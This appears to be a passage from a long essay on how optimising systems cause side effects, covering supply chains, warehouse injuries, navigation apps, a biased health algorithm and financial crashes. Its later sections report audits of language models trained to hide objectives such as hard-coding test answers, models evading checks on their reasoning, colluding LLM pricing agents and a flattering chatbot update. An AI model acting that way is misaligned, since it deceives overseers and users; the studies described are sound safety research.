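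The bullwhip effect meets the criteria for a proxy goal and for harm to something the goal leaves out. Each firm keeps down its own cost of stock and missed sales, and its suppliers pay for the spare stock and idle capacity they need to cope with swings in orders. The optimiser is a person or a fixed formula. Researchers have been able to predict and explain the effect for decades, but a shop can't detect it from its own records, where its orders look like a sensible response to sales. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares orders at different stages of the supply chain.

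### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in the beer game to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had roughly twice the students' costs. Models that reason before answering did much better. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, were 77% lower.

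The averages hide a new kind of bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with Qwen-3 4B, using identical customer demand and instructions. The shop's orders barely differed between runs, but the differences were larger for the wholesaler and largest for the distributor and factory. The differences also grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models themselves must have been the source.

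A common way to handle an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The variation remained with 10 or even 100 answers for each order. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy and so repeats mistakes such as overreacting to late orders.

Two other remedies worked. One capped each model's spending at twice total customer demand. The other used reinforcement learning to train a single model in all four roles through simulated games.

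| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained across all four roles | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

In the experiment most relevant to proxy objectives, each role had a separate model that was scored during training only on that role's costs. Together, these models performed worse than the untrained model. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that local objectives don't produce coordination.

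But the comparison makes it hard to establish that the failure came from what each model was trained to minimise. In the successful training, the version that worked best also scored each role on its own costs, but all four roles shared one model, which learned from the experience of all of them. The failure may therefore have come from training four separate models. A cleaner test would train four separate models on the whole chain's costs.

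These results are mildly encouraging for learned systems, since the better models handled an old side effect at lower cost than students did, and a simple spending limit removed much of the new one. But in a real supply chain the four roles usually belong to different companies, which have little reason to share a model or their cost data. The models were also small or already dated when the paper appeared, and newer ones may be steadier.

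### Thin stocks and rare shocks

A firm that holds little stock saves money every day but loses money on the rare occasions when deliveries stop. Suppose the grocery chain keeps an extra 1,000 cases of a product, or ten days' sales, to cover a port closure. At 2p a case per day, the reserve costs £7,300 a year. If a long closure happens once in 20 years, the chain spends £146,000 to save 1,000 sales, or £146 a case.

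Running out of infant formula, unlike running out of biscuits, might harm customers far more than it reduces a retail chain's profit, but the chain's accounts record only the lost profit. Keeping little stock can therefore be the right choice for the firm even when it is wrong for its customers, without anyone having made a mistake.

A missing £2 chip can hold up a car maker's production of a whole car. Suppose a firm builds 1,000 cars a day, earns £2,000 on each, and pays 40p a year to store a chip. A 60-day reserve of one type of chip costs £24,000 a year. If that chip runs short for 60 days once every 20 years, the reserve saves £120 million each time, or £6 million a year on average. Now suppose the car needs 1,000 types of chip, and one of them will run short every 20 years, but nobody knows which. Storing reserves of them all costs £24 million a year and still saves only £6 million.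 Whether a reserve is worthwhile therefore depends on how well the firm can predict which part will run short.

Car makers ran short of chips from late 2020 partly because they had cut their orders that spring, when sales collapsed. Chip makers had turned to electronics firms, whose sales were rising. When demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, car makers had to wait for chips that take months to produce. People often blame the shortage on lean manufacturing, in which parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them, and thin stocks did leave car makers with little time to react. Larger reserves would have delayed the shortage, but a few extra weeks of stock would have run out before the new chips arrived.

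Toyota is closely associated with lean manufacturing, yet after the 2011 earthquake in Japan it arranged for suppliers to hold months of stock of critical parts, including chips. During the global chip shortage, it kept its factories running longer than many of its rivals did, though it too cut production later in 2021.

Shortages can also contribute to the bullwhip effect, according to Chen and colleagues. When buyers expect a supplier to ration a product, they order more than they need, so the supplier can't tell how much of the demand is real.

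On the three tests, the proxy was the cost of holding parts, and some of the harm fell on workers and customers, whose losses that cost did not include. Managers, not learned models, decided to cut orders. They had at least some chance to foresee the general danger, as Toyota did, but it was much harder to foresee which parts would run out or for how long.

### Amazon's learned ordering system

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe a neural network that decides how many units of each product Amazon should buy. Its objective is cash. For each product and week, the reward is

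price × (the smaller of demand and stock) − unit cost × quantity ordered.

If the company has 80 units of a £10 product, customers want 100, and the company orders 90 more at £6 each, the reward is £800 − £540 = £260. The 20 units it could not supply count only as lost sales. The system maximises the total of these rewards, giving less weight to later ones.

The researchers trained the system in a simulator built from past records. They assumed that its orders do not affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times, so the simulator could replay the same history with different orders. The records covered 80,000 products between April 2017 and August 2019. The researchers used the first 104 weeks for training and the last 19 for testing.

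A real trial then ran for 26 weeks on 10,000 products, with the new system ordering a randomly chosen share of them. That system held about 12% less stock than Amazon's existing one, give or take 6 percentage points, with no measurable change in revenue.

This is good evidence that the system improved what it was built to improve, but it leaves out several things that matter to suppliers and to customers in a crisis. The reward contains no penalty for erratic orders. In the simulator, suppliers always deliver the full quantity, and nothing the system does can raise their costs or slow them down. Those assumptions would be reasonable for a corner shop, but they are less reasonable for what Madeka and colleagues call one of the largest supply chains in the world, because a supplier may depend on its orders.

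The designers recognised part of this problem. They warned publicly that when real suppliers deliver less than the full order, a policy that always buys more might do better than their simulator suggests. This weakness might leave shelves empty. They recommended constantly checking the simulator against reality, and wrote out a fuller version of the objective that includes suppliers' limits. They said much less about how the system's orders might affect the suppliers.

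The trial was also unlikely to reveal such effects. If a serious disruption occurs once in 20 years, a 26-week trial has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Because the trial assigned products at random, it could miss harm to suppliers. Suppose the new system's orders overstretch a supplier that sells Amazon 40 products, 20 in each half of the trial. Late deliveries would then affect both halves, and the comparison would show no difference. To detect this, a firm would have to assign whole suppliers to one system or the other and record how much each supplier's orders and costs varied.

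According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Alibaba uses a learned system called DeepStock at full scale to restock its Tmall shopping platform. Standard reinforcement learning proved highly sensitive to its settings and could produce orders that were hard to interpret, so DeepStock's designers steered it towards a classical rule of ordering enough to reach a target stock level. The rule also made training easier. With it, one learning method needed seven attempts at choosing its settings to beat a rival approach, down from 32.

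The rule makes orders easier to understand but doesn't guarantee that they will be steady. It belongs to the same family as the formula Chen and colleagues analysed, which amplifies swings whenever the target follows recent sales.

There is still little evidence on learned ordering systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work before DeepStock as limited to benchmarks, which overlooks Amazon's trial but is otherwise a fair warning. Harm might be undocumented because the systems are safe, because firms keep failures private, or because nobody has measured what happens to suppliers, and data on stock and revenue from a trial aren't enough to establish which.

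### Warehouse pace and injuries

Some of Amazon's internal studies of warehouse injuries are now public, providing rare evidence of what a firm knew. They appear in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee under Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of Amazon. The staff interviewed 135 people and received 285 documents from Amazon, but none of the internal messages they had requested. They report that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputes that comparison and says it measures itself against similar employers.

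The optimisers in this case are managers and fixed rules. According to the report, Amazon tracks how many items workers process per hour and, in some jobs, automatically sends warnings to the slowest 5%. The count is a proxy for cheap and punctual delivery, and it doesn't measure physical harm to workers, such as back pain.

In the first months of the pandemic in 2020, Amazon's injury rates unexpectedly fell to 40% below the previous year's. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why. Its researchers examined 42 possible factors using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They found that injuries were more common where people worked faster. In some warehouses, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning about speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury. Amazon had relaxed its rules on both speed and time off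 that spring, and the researchers thought this had contributed to the drop in injuries.

They recommended keeping the pause on warnings and testing more generous time off. Senior managers rejected both proposals and asked for others that would reduce injuries without slowing deliveries. (Amazon did limit warnings to the slowest 3% when it brought them back that October, but later returned to 5%.)

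The researchers then looked for the fastest pace that would keep the risk of injury below a chosen level, much as a routing program can plan deliveries within a limit on drivers' hours. For workers who pick items in robotic warehouses, they estimated that Amazon could raise the pace from 282 items an hour to 341 without increasing injuries. To do so, it would have to increase unpaid time off more than sevenfold and fill every vacancy, among other changes. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

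A later pilot moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. The picking rate first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but ended above 300. Amazon says it has introduced some job rotation, though the report could not connect this to the pilot.

### Whether Amazon knew that pace caused injuries

In 2022, Amazon's Project Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between the robotic containers that bring items to workers. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant evidence that speed caused injuries, and reported that faster workers were hurt less often. It suggested that some slower workers had a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty. On Core AI's advice, Amazon did not add the pauses.

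Core AI's data could not be used to track individual workers over time, so it could not show whether working slowly led to injuries or injuries led people to work slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 of 100 healthy people who work slowly are injured, compared with 6 of 100 healthy people who work fast. Another 50 people work slowly because they are still in pain from old injuries, and 10 of them are injured again. In total, 14 of the 150 slow workers are injured, or 9%, compared with 6% of the fast workers. Working fast appears safer, even though it raised the risk for healthy workers by half, from 4% to 6%.

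The same problem could affect Soteria's finding about warnings. People who are already in pain may slow down, receive a warning and then report an injury that the warning didn't cause. Soteria's factors included previous injuries, but not unreported aches. The early pandemic is also an imperfect experiment, because Amazon changed several policies at about the same time.

Another study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of a back injury rose. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a Washington Post story republished by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Amazon never enforced this limit because of the possible effect on "customer experience", and that workers told the Senate committee they regularly exceeded it.

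Amazon gives other reasons for not adopting the change. It told the committee that there were technical problems with the software, and said in a blog post that a pilot had shown the measure to be "ineffective", according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the company as calling the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and the premise of the Senate report "fundamentally flawed". Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reported that the company also accused Sanders of misleading the public.

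Washington state cited Amazon for unsafe conditions in 2021 and 2022 and accused it of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and the agency that heard the appeal overturned the citations, though the state planned to challenge that decision.

Amazon had detected the injuries, and by 2020 it had a large study linking them to pace. Its managers could therefore foresee that a faster pace might hurt people. How much of the harm came from speed itself remained in dispute. The strongest evidence against the company is the Senate HELP Committee's account that managers turned down Soteria's first proposals in 2020 for the sake of productivity, before Core AI had raised any doubts. This supports the view that firms often know about side effects, or at least have good reason to suspect them. It doesn't show that Amazon's managers privately accepted Soteria's conclusions, and the missing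 messages are the most likely place to find evidence of whether they did.

### Route-finding apps and side streets

A route-finding app looks for the quickest way to get one driver to a destination. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 10 minutes when empty, plus three seconds for every car that uses it in an hour. The app sends drivers down the side street for as long as that saves them time:

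| Cars on the side street | Minutes by side street | Total minutes drivers save |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 375 |
| 100 | 15 | 500 |
| 150 | 17.5 | 375 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 |

Traffic on the side street settles at 200 cars an hour. By then it is as slow as the main road, so nobody saves any time, and the residents have all those cars passing their doors.

An app that minimised the total travel time of all its users would send only 100 cars down the side street. This would be better for drivers and would also halve the traffic outside people's homes, but the benefit to residents would be a coincidence, because the app still wouldn't take them into account. If the side street were wide enough to stay fast, the same app would send everyone down it.

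In 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of its streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were directing commuters through them.

The proxy here is a driver's travel time, and the harm falls on residents and other drivers. A conventional search that engineers can explain chooses the route, even if a learned model forecasts the traffic. Residents notice the harm at once. The company can also foresee it, because it knows from its maps which streets are residential and from its data how many users it sends there. It could add a penalty of, for example, two minutes for using such a street. In the example, drivers would then stop switching at 160 cars, when the side street takes 18 minutes. Stopping them at 100 cars would require a five-minute penalty, and a driver in a hurry might then prefer a rival app without one.

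## What looking inside a system can show about its side effects

Engineers can read the search program that sends drivers down a side street, but they can't read a learned system in the same way. Interpretability covers the methods for finding out what a trained model computes and why it gives an output. An investigator looking at the grocery chain's ordering system might want to know any of three things:

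- Which inputs drove a decision, such as today's order for 180 cases of ice cream instead of the usual 100.
- What the system has learned to pursue, such as full shelves or a quirk in how its simulator counts late deliveries.
- What its orders will do to the world, including whether the chain's dairies stay in business.

A good answer to one of these questions may be no help with the others.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

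Shapley values are a common way to explain a single decision. They are named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 published a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the change in its output. Each input's share is the average amount it adds to that change, over every order in which the inputs could switch from their usual values to their values in that decision.

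Suppose two models each use recent sales and the weather forecast to decide how much ice cream to order:

| Recent sales | Forecast | Model A orders | Model B orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Mild | 100 | 100 |
| High | Mild | 130 | 150 |
| Usual | Hot | 110 | 130 |
| High | Hot | 180 | 180 |

Today sales are high and hot weather is forecast, so both models order 180 cases, 80 more than usual. In model A, if sales change first, they add 30 cases and the forecast then adds 50. If the forecast changes first, it adds 10 and sales then add 70. On average, sales account for 50 of the extra cases and the forecast for 30. In model B, sales add 50 and the forecast adds 30, whichever changes first.

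The two models therefore get the same explanation for today's order. But on a hot day after ordinary sales, model A orders 110 cases and model B orders 130.

In his Exeter speech, Hall objected that a single simplified explanation can fit several trading models that differ in subtle ways. He said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority support such explanatory techniques, but he would not let a manager blame a loss on the difference between a model and its explanation. He held the manager responsible for that difference because the manager had chosen a complex model over a simpler one. As a less dangerous approach, Hall suggested using deep learning to look for trading signals, then putting those signals into a more predictable conventional program. He understood that some firms already did this.

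An investigator can tell models A and B apart by testing them on a hot forecast with ordinary sales. Hall's objection is more serious when a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody has thought to try the revealing combination.

An accurate explanation of a model may also be a poor guide to the world. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a language model examined 32 medical prediction models by querying them. It found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of runs, though many of the other problems it reported did not pass a check on the model. The unexpected relationships it reported held in later patients no more often than those found by a regression scan, a simpler statistical search. If a prediction model has learned noise, an accurate description of the model will include that noise.

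### A pricing strategy designed to be readable

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) investigated the strategy behind high prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two sellers learned to set prices, but each used a neural network instead of a table of estimates.

Banerjee made the strategy easier to read by restricting the networks' inputs and possible moves. Each network received only four facts: its own price level, its rival's price level, the size and direction of the rival's recent price movement, and how long that movement had lasted. These facts give 375 possible situations, and in each one the network chose among six prices, ranging from four steps below the rival's current price to three steps above it, with a step of about 0.08. The whole strategy therefore fits in a table with 375 rows.

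After training, the sellers charged an average of 1.65, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. To learn how each seller responded to the other, Banerjee forced one to raise or cut its price for five periods, and repeated the test across 100 trained pairs:

| Forced change in one seller's price | Average response of the other seller |
|---|---|
| Up two steps | Up 1.27 steps |
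| Up three steps | Up 0.84 steps |
| Down two steps | Down 0.73 steps |
| Down three steps | Down 0.94 steps |

Banerjee interprets this as punishing price cuts and accommodating price rises, as the theory of collusion predicts. The test of price rises matters because earlier research found that standard Q-learning sellers punish those too, which is hard to explain as a sensible business strategy.

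But all six moves are relative to the rival's price, so a network that always matched its rival would also follow both cuts and rises, without having learned anything about punishment. The networks were not simply matching, which would have produced responses of two or three full steps, but the direction of their responses still doesn't establish that they had learned to retaliate.

Another test gives better evidence of what kept prices high. Banerjee started both sellers at a high price, forced one to undercut the other by three steps for a single period, and then let both choose freely. The cut raised that seller's profit by 0.04 at first but lowered it by 0.29 later, so undercutting reduced its profit overall.

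### Protecting a seller that cuts its price

Banerjee's countermeasure, an "order book", reduces that later loss. It works in three steps:

1. An operator, such as an online marketplace, asks buyers to commit to future purchases at a price well below the recent average.
2. The operator offers these commitments to the sellers, and the lowest bidder that meets the required discount wins them.
3. The winner keeps those customers at the agreed price for a fixed time, even if its rival retaliates.

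In one of Banerjee's examples, petrol costs 1 to supply, nearby stations charge 1.80, and buyers commit half of total demand at 1.56. If retaliation would normally reduce the price-cutter's profit to 0.20 per period, the price-cutter earns 0.38 with the commitments, which is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.56.

Banerjee trained new sellers in a market with such an order book, which covered half of demand for five periods at a time. The average price fell from 1.65 to 1.56, which closed 47% of the gap between the original price and the competitive price. When the sellers had different costs, the order book closed about 36% of the gap. In the forced-cut test, undercutting went from a net loss of 0.25 to a net gain of 0.57.

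The networks received no information about the order book, and it was used in only 10 of the 100 test runs. Most of the fall in prices must have come from a change in what the sellers had learned, not from discounted sales through the order book. Prices fell substantially only when buyers committed a large share of demand. When they committed 10% or 20%, the average price barely changed and was often slightly higher.

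Banerjee looked inside the networks only to read the value each one gave to each of the six moves. When prices were high and steady, networks trained with the order book gave a price cut the highest value 47% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. Banerjee treats this as secondary evidence and did not trace how the networks calculated the values. Almost all of the study's evidence about the strategy comes from changing prices and recording the response.

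The setting was also very simple, with two sellers who faced constant costs and unchanging demand and could choose among only 15 prices. Banerjee notes that the pricing software in the study of German petrol stations used deep learning too, but commercial software may use far more information than four facts about recent prices. With more inputs, the table of situations soon becomes too long for anyone to read.

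Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the calculations inside a network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of their successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. This limitation matters less for a stock-ordering system than for a general-purpose AI agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that these analyses can scale poorly to large models, and that engineers who find the mechanism behind a behaviour may still be unable to control that behaviour.

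### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find out what a language model had learned to pursue. They trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which are learned scorers used in place of human judgement. They also trained it not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate.

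*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, using interpretability tools and analysing its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A retailer auditing its own ordering system would normally have the training data and the written reward, but a supplier that suspects the system of harming it may have only a list of orders.

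Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was writing code that contains the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

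The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, and did not look inside the target. Tools that did look inside helped with some models but made the auditor less successful with others. On the hardest models to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

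The auditor sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. When it investigated a model that wrote test answers into its code, one tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

The success rates depend on how the researchers designed the test. Ten guesses is generous, and narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops by accident. But some of the models may have barely shown the behaviour being looked for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models in their main test showed the behaviour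 more strongly than the original model did.

Many of the side effects in supply chains and trading can arise without a hidden objective, though finding one would be valuable. For example, the grocery chain's engineers wrote the objective that leads their system to harm suppliers.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors can examine that reasoning too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models in the class of its GPT-6 Astra could evade its checks on their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company reporting a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well such checks work.

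A model can describe its reasoning accurately and still behave harmfully. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They compared the influences each model described in its reasoning, such as its rival's price, with those that statistically predicted what happened in the market. In the two-seller market, GPT-5's descriptions matched the data best, yet its sellers captured 56% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions were much less accurate, and its sellers captured 98%.

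Lee and Park conclude that reading models' reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion. In their subtitle, they claim that it "cannot detect" collusion, which is too strong because the collusive Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. A regulator who read their reasoning could have spotted the collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also describes earlier work in which such reasoning helped show that models avoided price cuts because they expected rivals to retaliate.

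*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also found a gap between understanding a model and catching its mistakes. In one experiment, researchers found internal signals that influenced the models' judgements about security flaws. But even a monitor that could see the correct answers did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict. In another experiment, a monitor could tell when a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact cause.

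### A readable rule with an unforeseen effect

Understanding the selling program in the 2010 flash crash took no interpretability research, since it followed a simple rule that tied sales to recent trading volume. A careful reader might have worried that the rule had no price limit, but could not have predicted the crash from the rule alone, because the crash also depended on what other traders did with the contracts.

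Interpretability can show how a system turns the information it receives into actions, but not how the market will respond, because that depends on people and programs outside the system. A system that plans ahead may contain predictions of the response, and investigators might learn to read them. However, those predictions could be wrong or leave out anything that doesn't affect the system's score.

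The grocery chain's dairies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a dairy supplies five chains and makes a profit of £1,500 a week. Each chain's system moves to daily deliveries, which adds £360 a week to the dairy's lorry costs. The dairy could absorb the increase from four chains, but all five add £1,800 and put it out of business. An engineer who fully understood one chain's system would know about its £360, but would also need to know what the other four were doing to predict the closure.

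### What a useful simulation needs

Defenders of interpretability can reply that once people know a system's strategy, they can simulate it under new conditions. The fund company could have tested its rule in 2010 against simulated traders who quickly resold whatever they bought. This is a good reply. Running the simulation requires only a copy of the program, but understanding the program helps people decide what to test. Someone who notices that a rule follows volume and ignores price has a reason to try a market with heavy trading but few buyers who hold what they buy.

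The simulation has to include the other participants, because the dairy always survives when only one chain is simulated. A firm rarely has its rivals' programs, so it must either guess how those programs behave or take part in a shared test. Hall recommends testing trading systems in simulated markets alongside other learning systems.

Those participants must also be able to change their strategies. Banerjee's theory predicts that if sellers' strategies stay fixed, longer buyer commitments protect a price-cutter at least as much as shorter ones, as long as the committed sales earn it more than it would make under retaliation. But when sellers trained afresh with 40% of demand committed, the average price was 1.57 with three-period commitments and 1.62 with five-period ones. Banerjee explains that changing the commitment length also changes which situations the sellers encounter and learn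 from. A simulation that kept the old strategies would not show this effect.

Ordinary past data won't contain every condition that matters. Hall wants testers to search for scenarios that make a system fail, because a neural network may not respond smoothly as conditions change. He also wants them to repeat the tests, since a system that keeps learning may lose what it learned earlier or change in response to other systems.

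Finally, the simulation has to include the harm. Suppliers could not go bankrupt in the simulator that Amazon's researchers used to train their ordering system, so running it could not show whether the system would bankrupt them, however well the engineers understood the system. To find out how its own system affects dairies, the grocery chain would need to ask them for their costs and cash reserves and add these to the simulator.

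## What monitoring can show, and what it misses

The grocery chain could record which dairies close after its system starts ordering from them, instead of simulating its suppliers. This is monitoring, which means watching a system's actions and their results while it is in use. Monitoring requires no theory of how the system works, and it includes how other people react, which an engineer can't learn by inspecting a model. But someone has to choose what to record, then separate the system's effects from those of other events at the time.

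### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial prediction software to decide who needs one. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) audited one widely used tool. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, with no record of race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. The hospital in the study treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

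The researchers could link the scores to later bills and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients at the cut-off were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, but anyone who checked only the costs would have concluded that the tool treated both groups alike. Black patients generally got less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 a year less on average than that of White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

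A count of diagnosed conditions has a similar flaw, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The researchers therefore looked at test results too. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. First, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group selected by a model that predicted cost, and 26.7% of the top group selected by one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second comparison better indicates what a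 hospital could achieve, because a real model has to predict illness from insurance claims, whereas the simulation assumes the hospital already knows how ill everyone is.

Human review made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. They made up 19.2% of the people who joined, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

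The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

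New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the manufacturer's parent company, on 25 October 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told it to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. The letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators' case therefore did not depend on what the designers knew.

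Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm as accurate for its original purpose and called on hospitals to ensure that underserved patients got effective care. The manufacturer was right about the accuracy, since the tool did predict costs well. But if a company that sells cost predictions and a hospital that uses them to measure need each check only their own part, neither will find the problem.

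In this case, a learned model optimised a proxy, which harmed patients whose illness the proxy undercounted. The bias had gone undetected, but the manufacturer replicated the finding quickly, which suggests that it could have found the bias earlier. This supports the claim that firms can often find side effects by looking for them.

Later researchers have reduced the amount of data such checks need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients' records. But it can only compare targets that somebody has already recorded.

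### A chatbot update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

For this update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a proxy for whether an answer helped. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

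Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with other users'. Users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' positive responses more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

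By Sunday 27 April the company knew the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. The test measured whether users liked the update, and they did. Testing more users would have made OpenAI surer of that without showing whether flattery was good for them. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release.

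OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. The last promise helps most with side effects that nobody has measured, because it allows a tester's concerns to count before the tester can quantify the problem.

Flattery is easier to spot than most supply chain harms because anyone can see it in a single answer, whereas an order for 180 cases of ice cream looks the same whether or not it is ruining the supplier.

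### Reconstructing a crash from trading records

The flash crash of May 2010 was over within minutes, but American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and investigators had to collect and match records that each venue kept in its own way.

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of orders and trades, called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It tracks an order for shares or share options from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. It doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the sale of E-Mini contracts that begins the regulators' account of the crash. The CFTC oversees futures records separately. Since 2018, the European Union has required trading records to identify the algorithm behind a decision to trade.

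Records like these make it faster to find out who sold, to whom and in what order, but they don't show why a program sold or how many people would have bought at a slightly lower price.

Most outside researchers can't see private data on orders within each trading day. Without that data, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) could not test whether AI makes flash crashes worse. It instead used American investors' quarterly reports of their holdings to test whether portfolios were becoming more alike. Those reports may not show a crash that begins and ends in one afternoon.

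Even regulators who have the records can miss a danger that appears only under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which several firms trained trading agents on overlapping data with similar goals. The agents' positions were about equally correlated in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3% because every agent responded to the same stress signal. It proposes that firms disclose which data and models they share, so that a supervisor knows about the common dependence before markets come under stress.

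A regulator also cannot find this danger by auditing firms one at a time. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) proves that every agent can pass its own audit while the market they form is extremely fragile.

### Measuring resemblance without sharing clients' trades

Firms are unlikely to share their clients' trades just so someone can measure how similar the trades are. Kohli proposes a way to estimate that similarity from totals alone.

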